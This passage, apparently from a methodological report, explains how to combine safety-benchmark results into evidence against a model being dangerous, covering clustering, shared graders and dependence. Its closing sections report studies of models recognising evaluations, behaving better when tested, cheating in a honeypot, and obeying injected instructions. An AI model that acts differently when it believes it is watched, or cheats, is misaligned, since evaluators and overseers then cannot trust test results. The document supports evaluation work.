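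To support "safe in every category", the developer has to reject "dangerous in at least one", which is the union of the three danger hypotheses. The method for rejecting it is the intersection-union test, which statisticians usually date to a 1982 paper by Roger Berger. An earlier report version, *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980), gives the example of a buyer who wants upholstery fabric that meets nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. The buyer tests each property separately, at the same significance level, and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test.

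For p-values and S-values, the rule becomes

p = max(p₁, p₂, …, p_K)

S = min(S₁, S₂, …, S_K).

The combined S-value for the three harms is therefore 4.3 bits, the figure for weapons.

Suppose the model is dangerous on weapons. The developer will wrongly certify it only if all three tests, including the weapons test, reject their danger hypotheses. The weapons test wrongly rejects with probability at most α, the significance level, so the chance of wrongly certifying the model is also at most α. The same argument works for the other harms.

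This argument holds whether or not the tests are independent. Berger saw this as a practical advantage. Some of the nine fabric measurements are counts, others are continuous, and some are probably correlated, so a realistic joint model would be very hard to build. Each test must still be valid on its own.

The test is easy to confuse with the union-intersection test, which rejects a conjunction if any one of its parts is rejected. *Familial inference* (2022) describes the two as opposites and traces the union-intersection test to a 1953 paper by Roy. Only the union-intersection test needs a correction for the number of tests. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (2014), Berger corrected people who had called his method by the wrong name.

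### Why more benchmarks can't raise the minimum

Suppose the developer extends the claim to a fourth harm and runs 1,000 clean prompts for it. That benchmark gives 14.5 bits, but the combined S-value stays at 4.3. With only 100 clean prompts, it would give 1.45 bits, and the combined S-value would fall to 1.45. Adding a harm makes the claim stronger, so the evidence for the claim can only stay the same or get weaker.

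Testing the fourth harm can raise the combined S-value if the claim already covered that harm but nobody had tested it. An untested category supplies 0 bits, so the whole claim had 0 bits of support before the test. A developer who says "safe in every category" therefore needs a list of the categories, because testing only the harms that have benchmarks is not enough.

Otherwise, the developer can raise the combined S-value only by running more prompts in the weakest category. If the same 2,820 prompts had been divided equally among the three harms, each harm and the combination would have had an S-value of 13.6 bits. An equal split makes sense only when the limits are equal, since a limit of 0.1% for weapons would require about ten times as many clean prompts for the same S-value.

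Under mild conditions, the error rate from taking the minimum can reach α, so a developer who wants to cap the risk at 5% has no room to relax the rule. Berger showed that the worst case is a product that just fails one standard and easily meets all the others. For example, a model that is exactly at the limit on weapons and never harmful otherwise will pass every other test, so the decision depends on the weapons test alone. The rule can look too cautious because the error rate is lower in some other cases. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) points out that if two independent tests both have true null hypotheses, the chance of wrongly rejecting both is α². For a model exactly at the limit on two harms, that is 0.25% instead of 5%.

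Berger also used a theorem by Erich Lehmann to show that, under stricter conditions, no comparable rule accepts good products more often. The comparison covers rules that have the same cap on wrong acceptances and in which a better measurement can never turn a pass into a fail.

Requiring a model to pass every benchmark makes a safe model more likely to fail. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) shows that when a product has to pass every test, the significance level needs no adjustment but the power does. With a limit of 1% and 1,000 prompts, a model with a harm rate of 0.2% has about a 95% chance of passing. If it has to pass ten such independent benchmarks, its chance falls to about 58%. The developer can bring the overall chance back to 95% by raising the chance on each benchmark to 99.5%, which takes about 1,440 prompts per benchmark instead of 1,000.

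An easier remedy would be to relax the significance level of each test, which *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions as an option for tests with low power. This may be reasonable in exploratory research, but in Berger's worst case, relaxing each test from 5% to 10% doubles the chance of certifying a dangerous model.

### Whether "safety" benchmarks test one hypothesis

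To apply these rules, the developer must know which evaluations concern the same harm. Several studies from 2026 ran many models on many benchmarks and found that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to which harm it concerns.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. To give each model one ability score per benchmark, they used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates ability while allowing for the difficulty of each question. For the 134 models with complete scores, they looked for a few underlying factors that could account for the correlations between benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two together explained 69% and three explained 77%.

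Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the first factor refusal strictness. Ability scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had correlations of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, where models score higher for answering harmless requests that look harmful. The second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. The third, contextual harm, combined AdvBench with a health benchmark. These were the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by matching text strings, so the third factor may partly reflect the scoring method. The researchers consider only the existence of at least two factors robust, and they warn that the factor names are summaries of the pattern.

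The importance of scoring is clearer in a larger set of benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of the benchmarks, after dropping those that gave unreliable rankings or barely separated the models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as refusal, bias or reasoning, and checked whether those in the same group ranked the models similarly. Capability benchmarks usually did, but many correlations among benchmarks for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content were close to zero or negative.

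Desai and colleagues also compared the effects of concept and score format. In a joint analysis with three formats, sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14). When they used only two formats, graded by a language model or not, a shared concept had no positive effect. They don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, since a concept like bias may cover several distinct behaviours. Their concept labels are also broad.

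The agreement looks even weaker for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung et al., 2026) tested 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures compliance with harmful tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in its data, and ODCV-Bench measures whether it breaks rules to meet a target. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of violations on ODCV-Bench, but the hidden instructions in AgentDojo succeeded against it every time.

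Li and colleagues measured overall agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. They found W = 0.10, which if anything suggests disagreement, with a p-value of 0.94 for the hypothesis that the rankings are unrelated. They interpret this as consistent with four independent dimensions of safety, but the data are too limited to show much about that. A p-value of 0.94 is only 0.09 bits of evidence against the hypothesis that the rankings are unrelated, which is not evidence that the hypothesis is true. The calculation also used only 11 models, and ten of them tied at zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark hardly ranked the models.

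Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that such small panels can mislead. In their first seven models, safety on AgentHarm seemed to trade off against scores on R-Judge, which asks models to recognise unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions, with a correlation of −0.64. With all 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Their analysis of the full panel retained no common factor, and the median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22.

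### Where the studies conflict

One study found three factors and another found none, but these results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different benchmarks and very different numbers of models. The usual method keeps a factor only if it is stronger than the factors that appear in random data of the same size. With 18 models, random data can produce strong factors, so a real one could easily go undetected. Wang and colleagues say their panel is too small for any claim about underlying factors. They also found a strong correlation, 0.72, between safety on AgentHarm and safety on a separate jailbreak test, both of which measure compliance with harmful requests. This was across 19 models, after adjusting for general knowledge, and the 95% interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97.

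The studies conflict more substantially over refusal benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between two of them, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, while Desai and colleagues found that refusal benchmarks often agree weakly. Format may explain part of the difference. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both use language models to grade free-form answers, while Desai and colleagues' refusal group also includes a multiple-choice benchmark, whose rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests. The 0.89 correlation is also not typical of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, in which five of the eight benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests and are spread across all three factors.

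None of the four studies supports treating "safety" as a single quantity. A developer with results from eight safety benchmarks should therefore start by assuming that the benchmarks test several hypotheses, and combine the results as claims about different harms. A benchmark such as OR-Bench-Hard doesn't belong in the combination, because it measures refusals of harmless requests, which are a different kind of failure.

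Even a correlation of 0.89 between two benchmarks doesn't justify pooling their counts. Suppose every model's harm rate is ten times as high on one benchmark as on the other. The correlation is then perfect, but a model with a rate of 0.5% on the easier benchmark has a rate of 5% on the harder one, so it meets a 1% limit only on the easier one.

### Correlated scores and dependent errors

Fisher's method requires independent results, but a high correlation between benchmarks doesn't rule it out. The correlation of 0.89 comes from comparing many models, some of which refuse far more than others. An S-value concerns one model, whose harm rates are fixed. For that model, two results are independent if chance variation in one, such as an unlucky draw of prompts, doesn't help predict chance variation in the other.

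Suppose half of all models have a harm rate of 2% and the other half 10%, and a developer tests each model on two benchmarks of 500 prompts drawn separately from the same source. Across models, the two scores will have a correlation of about 0.94, because a model with a high rate tends to do badly on both. For any one model, the two counts are still independent. If a model with a 2% rate has 14 harmful outputs on the first benchmark instead of the expected 10, the expected number on the second is still 10.

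Statisticians can separate the two parts with a standard identity:

covariance of scores across models = covariance of true rates + average covariance of errors within a model

The first term on the right concerns what the benchmarks measure, and the second determines whether a developer can use a method that assumes independence. In the example, the second term is zero. The main analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues has the same structure. Their statistical model assumes that responses to different benchmarks are independent once the abilities of the model being tested are fixed. The study doesn't show that this assumption holds for any particular pair of evaluations.

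If it does hold, two 5-bit results from highly correlated benchmarks still combine to 7.0 bits against both hypotheses being true. The correlation could matter to a developer who uses prior odds, because a clean result on one benchmark would make a low harm rate on the other more plausible.

Two benchmarks can rank models in unrelated orders and still have dependent errors for one model, for example if the same careless grader marked that model's answers on both. Cross-model correlations can't rule out this dependence. To find it, a developer has to look at how the evaluations were run, including where the prompts came from and who or what graded the outputs.

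## Evaluations that share prompts, samples or graders

Fisher's method and adding clean results both require the evaluations to be independent. This means that, for a fixed model and a true hypothesis, the result of one evaluation must not change the probabilities of the other's results.

Two sets of prompts drawn separately from a large source meet this condition, even though they test the same model. The results become dependent when the evaluations share something left to chance, such as a batch of prompts that happened to be unusually easy.

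The same condition applies within a single benchmark. The formula for a clean result, p = (1 − θ)^n, multiplies one factor per prompt, which assumes that the prompts are independent trials.

### Prompts from the same template

Benchmarks often contain clusters of similar prompts, made for example by filling one template with the names of different weapons. A model that refuses one prompt in a cluster will probably refuse the others, so each further prompt adds less evidence. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts in the same cluster. It is 0 if their outcomes are no more related than those of prompts from different clusters, and 1 if the two outcomes are always the same. With a harm rate of 1% and ρ = 0.1, the chance that a prompt leads to a harmful output rises from 1% to 10.9% if another prompt in its cluster has led to one.

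The standard correction uses the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the number of harmful outputs. With m prompts per cluster,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For clusters of 10 with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts count as 274 independent ones. If none produces a harmful response, the result gives 4.0 bits against a harm rate of 1% or more, compared with 7.5 bits if all 520 were independent.

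Kaur calls this shortcut a first-order heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model. In that model, each cluster has its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1). An average rate of 1% and ρ = 0.1 fix the two parameters of the distribution at 0.09 and 8.91, which sum to 9. The chance that a cluster of ten prompts is clean is then

(1 − 0.09/9) × (1 − 0.09/10) × … × (1 − 0.09/18) = 0.932.

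Each factor is the chance that a prompt is clean given that all earlier prompts in its cluster were clean. It rises from 99% for the first prompt to 99.5% for the tenth, because a cluster with a run of clean outputs is more likely to have a low rate. The probability that all 52 clusters are clean is 0.026, or 5.3 bits.

| Treatment of the 520 clean prompts | Chance that a cluster of 10 is clean | S-value against a rate of 1% or more |
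|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90.4% | 7.5 bits |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.1 | 93.2% | 5.3 |
| Effective sample size, ρ = 0.1 | 94.8% | 4.0 |

The last two figures differ because the design effect describes the variance of the count, while a clean result depends only on the chance of a count of zero. Clustering raises the variance largely because a few clusters produce several harmful outputs each. The extra outputs don't affect the chance of a clean result, because one harmful output already rules it out. Ten clustered prompts are therefore equivalent to about 5.3 independent ones for estimating a rate, but about 7 for a clean result.

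The beta-binomial figure isn't the only possible answer either, because ρ doesn't determine how harm is distributed among clusters. Suppose 9.2% of clusters have a harm rate of 10.9% and the rest have a rate of zero. The average rate is still 1% and ρ is still 0.1, but the clean run gives 4.9 bits. If instead a tenth of the clusters each have the same outcome for all ten prompts, and prompts in the other clusters are independent, the clean run gives 6.8 bits.

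A developer with a clean run also can't estimate ρ from it, since the outcomes don't vary. The estimate has to come from other models or from the prompts themselves. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompts, grouping them by similarity of meaning. It scores several benchmarks on a scale where 0.5 means randomly scattered prompts and 1 means strong clustering. HarmBench's three parts scored between 0.61 and 0.66, and four sets of attacks from Garak, a security-testing tool, scored between 0.73 and 0.88.

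Llewellyn and colleagues report that usual methods overestimate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Correcting for this would reduce the 7.5 bits from 520 clean prompts to between 1.3 and 5.8 bits. This correction is harsh because it counts each cluster of prompts as a single sample, whatever its size. The researchers tested only two small models, so the factors may not apply to the models developers release today.

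### Repeated responses to one prompt

Developers often sample several responses to each prompt, which creates another kind of cluster. In the extreme case, a model runs at temperature 0, so it always chooses the most probable next token and its repeated responses are almost identical. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values with 225 scenarios, therefore does not count repeated runs as separate observations. Counting them separately would raise the sample from 225 to 6,750 and understate the standard errors by a factor of about 5.5. In a safety benchmark of the same size with no harmful responses, the same mistake would raise the evidence against a harm rate of 1% or more from 3.3 bits to 98 bits.

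At higher temperatures, responses vary more but remain correlated. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The intra-cluster correlation was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

Whether repeated responses count as independent depends on the claim being tested. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) sampled at least 240 responses to each of ten prompts in which an employer orders a harmful action. They treat the responses as independent when comparing models on a single prompt, because only the sampling varies. Since "ten prompts are not 2,460 independent observations", they use the prompt as the unit of analysis when comparing models on all ten.

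In another test by Del Pinal and colleagues, two differently trained models objected to a planned change in their goals in 71% and 52.5% of responses. Treating the 480 responses from each model as independent gives about 28 bits against the hypothesis of no difference. The researchers instead compared the models' rates on each of the 48 prompts, which gives about 22 bits.

Human red teams produce clusters too. According to Kaur, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. A second independent trial requires restarting the whole campaign with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first attempt. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to overstate the evidence by counting individual prompts as separate trials.

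### Resampling whole families

When a model has produced some harmful outputs on a benchmark, a developer can use the cluster bootstrap to account for clustering without estimating ρ. This method draws whole clusters at random with replacement, recalculates the harm rate, and repeats this many times to see how much the rate varies. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes the method for repeated responses and for questions that share a passage.

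In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) used a multilingual benchmark built from 200 HarmBench requests, with up to 15 harmful variants of each request in each of 60 languages. Because variants of the same request are related, they estimated uncertainty by resampling the original requests and keeping all the variants of each one together. Olmo-3.1-32B complied with 13.7% of the translated prompts, with a 95% interval from 12.2% to 15.2%. About 2,000 independent prompts would give an interval of that width, although the benchmark could contain as many as 180,000 harmful variants.

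The bootstrap fails when a model complies with no requests. Olmo complied with none of the original English requests, so no resample of the prompt families contains any compliance, and the bootstrap interval runs from 0.0% to 0.0%. An exact calculation for 200 independent prompts puts the upper bound at 1.5%. The S-value against a rate of 1% or more is only 2.9 bits, so the bootstrap interval makes the English result look far more certain than it is.

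P-values are also less reliable when there are few clusters. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 20 items, with many responses to each. In one test on harmful compliance, the standard large-sample method gave p = 0.025, or 5.3 bits, while a cluster bootstrap gave p = 0.18, or 2.5 bits. The effect had the same direction in 99.5% of the resamples, but a few resamples had so little variation in harmful compliance that their standard errors became unstable. The paper kept 0.025 as its main result. Neither p-value is very reliable with so few items and such a rare outcome.

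### Prompts that appear in two benchmarks

Separate benchmarks can contain the same prompts under different names. A developer who ran both HarmBench and the multilingual benchmark built from it would test many of the same requests twice. Measurements within one study can also share prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), two sets of measurements each have 195 prompt identifiers, but both contain the same 75 distinct prompts. The paper states that its cluster counts can't be added across measurements.

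For two clean results, simple limits apply to the combined evidence. The combined p-value is the probability that both evaluations are clean, which can't exceed the probability that either one is. If the dependence is positive, a clean first result makes a clean second result more likely, so the combined p-value is at least the product of the separate p-values. In bits,

larger of S₁ and S₂ ≤ combined S-value ≤ S₁ + S₂.

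Two clean runs of 520 prompts each therefore provide between 7.5 and 15.1 bits of evidence against a harm rate of 1% or more. If the second benchmark repeats 200 prompts from the first and the model always gives the same response to the same prompt, the 840 distinct prompts provide 12.2 bits.

If the developer reruns all 520 prompts and samples new responses, the answer depends on how the harm is spread over the prompts in the source:

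| How a harm rate of 1% arises | Combined S-value of the two clean runs |
|---|---|
| 1% of prompts always draw a harmful output | 7.5 bits |
| 2% of prompts draw one half of the time | 11.3 |
| Every prompt draws one 1% of the time | 15.1 |

In the first row, the rerun adds nothing because its results were certain after the first run. In the last row, the prompts are interchangeable, so new responses to the same prompts are as informative as responses to new prompts.

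These limits assume each S-value already allows for clustering within its own benchmark. The upper limit also fails if the benchmarks' results are negatively dependent. Suppose a developer splits a list of 1,000 prompts into two benchmarks of 500, and exactly ten of the prompts draw harmful outputs. If the first benchmark is clean, all ten are in the second, so the two can't both be clean.

Overlap can be harder to find than a repeated prompt. Reynolds (2026) notes in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that shared data or model lineage can make evidence dependent even when it looks independent. Two benchmarks whose prompts came from the same language model might have this problem. Kaur describes AdvBench and HarmBench as partly redundant, but the evidence is weak, because by Kaur's measures they are about as far from each other as from ordinary user queries.

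### One grader for two evaluations

Two evaluations can share a grader and still be independent if the grader's errors are independent of each other. Suppose a grader has a 20% chance of missing each harmful output, regardless of what else it missed. Two sets of 520 prompts with no flagged outputs then give 6.0 bits each, which still add up to 12.0. The results become dependent when one chance event affects the grading of many outputs across both sets, for example when a tired person grades both benchmarks on the same afternoon.

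The chance event may be the choice of wording for an automated grader's instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had one language model apply them to the same stored responses to 400 HarmBench requests. The measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version. For MiniMax M2, one version found no harmful responses, while two others put the rate at 4.2%. Zhang had no human labels to show which version was most accurate.

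Results can be dependent because they share a grader wording. Suppose a developer picks one of two wordings at random and uses it to grade two sets of 520 prompts. One wording catches every harmful output and the other catches only 30%. If the harm rate is 1%, each set has a 10.8% chance of appearing clean, which is 3.2 bits. But after the first set appears clean, the probability that the developer picked the lenient wording rises from 50% to 97.5%, and the chance that the second set appears clean rises to 20.5%. Together the two clean results give 5.5 bits, rather than the 6.4 bits they would give if the developer had picked a wording separately for each set. If the developer always uses the lenient wording, the problem is systematic bias instead.

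Some developers grade each output several times and take a majority vote. *The Safety Operator* (2026) uses five passes to guard against faults such as temporary server failures and badly formatted verdicts, which can occur even at temperature 0. Voting helps with errors that differ between passes, but a grader often repeats its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked models to rate the same items ten times and found that the repeated ratings had correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, depending on the model and the instructions. Ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.50, even an unlimited number would be worth two.

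### The same result counted twice

If a developer scores the same stored outputs a second time and the verdicts don't change, the second result is a copy of the first. A 5-bit result counted twice is still 5 bits of evidence, but Fisher's method treats the copy as new evidence and gives 7.0 bits. Counting the result ten times gives 22.0 bits.

Copies also increase the rate of false alarms. With ten evaluations, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value below 0.05 when the S-values sum to more than 22.7 bits. If all ten are copies, a single result above 2.27 bits is enough, which happens about 21% of the time when the hypothesis is true. The false alarm rate is 9.3% for a set of two copies and approaches 37% as the number of copies grows.

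Exact copies are easy to remove once someone notices them, but partial copies, such as two benchmarks that share half their prompts, are harder to handle because the second result contains some new evidence.

### Brown's correction

In 1975 the statistician Morton Brown published a version of Fisher's method for dependent tests. It starts from the same statistic, T, which is twice the sum of the S-values in nats. For K independent tests with strictly valid p-values, T has a mean of 2K and a variance of 4K. Dependence leaves the mean at 2K, because averages add whether or not the quantities are related. It changes the variance to

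V = 4K + 2 × (sum of the covariances over all pairs of tests),

where each covariance is between the two tests' contributions to T. Positive covariances make very large and very small totals more common than Fisher's method expects.

Brown approximates the distribution of T by a chi-squared distribution with f degrees of freedom, stretched by a factor c. A stretched distribution of this kind has a mean of cf and a variance of 2c²f. Setting these equal to 2K and V gives

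c = V/(4K) and f = 8K²/V.

The corrected p-value is the chance that a chi-squared variable with f degrees of freedom exceeds T/c. For two tests whose S-values have a correlation of r, c is 1 + r and f is 4/(1 + r). Two results of 5 bits then combine as follows:

| Correlation between the S-values | Combined S-value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 bits |
| 0.2 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 5.0 |

The first row is Fisher's method, and the last row correctly counts a duplicated result once. For the rows in between, the correction is approximate, because distributions with the same mean and variance can have different tails. Like Fisher's method, it also works less well with benchmark counts, because their conservative p-values give T a mean below 2K.

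The main difficulty is estimating the covariances. They describe how two results would vary together if someone repeated both evaluations many times on the same model, but a developer usually has only one result from each. Correlations across models can't replace them, because those also reflect differences in the models' true harm rates. If neither evaluation found a failure, resampling the outputs gives a covariance of zero however closely the evaluations are related. To measure the effect of a shared grader, the developer would have to repeat the grading with different graders or instructions. When none of this is practical, the developer can use combination rules that are valid under any dependence.

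Resampling works better when two evaluations share test cases and their results vary. In *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores*, Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov (2026) resampled the shared cases and recalculated every score from each resample, so they could estimate the covariance between scores directly. As an illustration, they scored two credit-risk models on the same 300 loan records for accuracy, robustness and explainability, then multiplied the two models' scores as if the models formed a chain. The product was 0.827, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.71.

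With the covariance included, the 95% interval for the product ran from 0.787 to 0.867. Assuming independence narrowed it to 0.796 to 0.857. Sokolov and colleagues pass a system only if its whole interval lies above the required threshold. With a threshold of 0.79, the system would pass if independence were assumed but would be "undecided" with the covariance included. The assumption changes the verdict only for thresholds near the ends of the intervals. In a second illustration, a simulated pair of checks on an AI agent's actions, the correlation was 0.31 and assuming independence made the interval 11% too narrow.

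Ignoring dependence can also make a result look less certain than it is. When Sokolov and colleagues combined the accuracy, explainability and robustness of a credit-risk model, some correlations were negative, and assuming independence usually made the interval slightly too wide. In simulations where they knew the true score, intervals that assumed independence contained it between 80.2% and 99.8% of the time, depending on the sign and strength of the correlations. Intervals that allowed for covariance contained it 94.1% to 97.1% of the time, close to the intended 95%.

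## Assumptions that all the evaluations share

Brown's correction deals with chance events that affect several evaluations, such as one careless afternoon of grading, which might not happen again if the developer repeated everything. A false assumption stays false in every repeat. Suppose an automated grader never recognises instructions for making a nerve agent when they are written as computer code. For any one model, the results of separate evaluations are still independent, so Brown's correction changes nothing and clean results still add up. But the grader will miss those instructions every time, so the total contains no evidence about whether the model writes such instructions as code.

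Greenland and Rafi write the hypothesis that a sum of K S-values tests as

H & A₁ & A₂ & … & A_K,

where H is the hypothesis the evaluations share, here that the model is dangerous, and each A is the set of background assumptions in one evaluation. If only A₁ is false, the other evaluations still count against H. If the same false assumption appears in every set, it can explain the whole total while H remains true.

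### The most that clean results can show

Suppose that if a model is dangerous, there is a probability ε that a shared fault makes every evaluation clean. Without the fault, the chance of N clean prompts at a harm rate of θ is (1 − θ)^N, as before. The total chance of a clean record is then

p = ε + (1 − ε) × (1 − θ)^N.

More prompts shrink the second term towards zero but don't affect the first. The p-value therefore can't fall below ε, and

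S ≤ log2(1/ε).

At ε = 5%, the cap is 4.3 bits, no matter how many benchmarks the developer runs. The table shows how soon clean results reach the cap when the limit is 1%.

| Clean prompts | No shared fault | ε = 0.1% | ε = 1% | ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.9 bits | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 520 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 1,040 | 15.1 | 9.9 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| 5,200 | 75.4 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 4.3 |

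At ε = 5%, one clean run of 520 prompts comes within 0.14 bits of the cap, so nine more runs of the same size can add no more than 0.14 bits. If a model with a 1% harm rate has passed 1,040 prompts, the probability that a shared fault is responsible is 99.95%. That fault would also make the next thousand prompts come back clean, so they are hardly worth running.

Likelihood ratios have the same cap, because the probability of a clean record can't exceed 1 under any rival hypothesis. With ε at 5%, a developer who starts from even odds can't get the odds of danger below 1 to 20, so no amount of clean testing would reach the 6.6 bits that the earlier release rule required. Taking the minimum S-value over several harms doesn't help, since that rule needs each test to be valid.

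ε is the probability of a fault given a dangerous model, which can differ from the probability across all models. If one model in a hundred hides its behaviour from testers, but one in ten dangerous models does, ε is 0.1 and the cap is 3.3 bits. Using the rate for all models would wrongly give 6.6 bits.

Kaur uses information theory to derive a similar limit. If a model infers that it is being tested and adopts a single policy for all the tests, everything the evaluators see depends on that policy. All the evaluations together can't carry more information about the model's safety than the choice of policy does. If safe and dangerous models would both adopt a policy of behaving well, the evaluators learn nothing about which kind they have.

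### Choosing ε

One objection is that ε is a judgement, not a frequency. Readers who disagree about ε will also disagree about the S-value. From the same 5,200 clean prompts, a reader who sets ε at 1% gets 6.6 bits and a reader who sets it at 20% gets 2.3.

In principle, a developer could estimate ε by running the evaluations on models already known to be dangerous and counting how many pass. But to get a p-value below 0.05 against an ε of 5% or more, the developer would need to test at least 59 such models and catch every one. For an ε of 1% or more, the number rises to 299. Few developers have even 59 naturally dangerous models to test. Researchers can deliberately train models, called model organisms, to have hidden objectives or deceptive habits, but then the estimate depends on how closely these resemble a model that became dangerous by accident.

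A developer can instead leave ε out and report the bits as conditional on the assumption: "15.1 bits against a harm rate of 1% or more, if the grader recognises this harm and the model behaves in tests as it does in use". Readers can then cap the bits using their own ε. People may quote the number without the condition, but the developer can make that harder by printing the capped figures for a few values of ε beside it.

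Sometimes the assumption is so doubtful that a conditional figure is of little use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is the most widely discussed possible fault that all the evaluations could share. If dangerous models can tell tests from real use and behave better in tests, every evaluation could give a clean result.

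Current models are good at telling evaluations from ordinary use when asked. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from an evaluation. It answered yes for 98.9% to 100% of the records from each of six groups of standard evaluations, and for 5.38% of records from ordinary use. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions.

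Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found a less complete separation in *EvalDetectBench*, which tested 12 models on a more varied collection of 413 evaluation records and 333 records of real use. They scored each model by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random evaluation record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing scores 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

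Neither study shows what a model recognises while it answers a prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model may classify a record correctly when asked without having recognised the test when it answered the original prompt.

Evidence that awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, described experiments in which removing this awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made such behaviour less common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements that they are in a test have little effect on what they do.

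The disagreement may arise partly because researchers are measuring different things. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. At classifying conversation records, 24 of them beat chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. But some of the models were mainly recognising the benchmark format. When the researchers used prompts whose format did not reveal their purpose, the AUROC of gemma2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

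Nayan and colleagues compared six measures related to awareness, including both of these tests and a reading of the model's internal activity. Only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant. Models that were better at recognising tests changed their behaviour less when the framing of a harmful request changed (a correlation of −0.79). With 32 to 36 models per comparison, a correlation had to be about 0.35 or stronger to be significant, so the study may have missed weaker ones. Still, a developer can't rule out this fault by showing that a model scores poorly on one measure of awareness.

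In the same study, Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests from HarmBench with different framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the requests in their original wording, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. These averages don't support the researchers' conclusion that tests make models look safer than they are, since the models complied slightly more often when told about a grader than when told the situation was real. But averages can hide large effects on individual models. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

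The newest results for frontier models are also mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them its purpose made a large difference. True and false descriptions of the purpose moved their success rate in opposite directions.

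*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which adding one sentence to the prompt had a large effect on how often a model cheated. The task was a honeypot, which offers the model a tempting way to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers one environment. The result may also be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the added sentence told the model roughly what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a benchmark.

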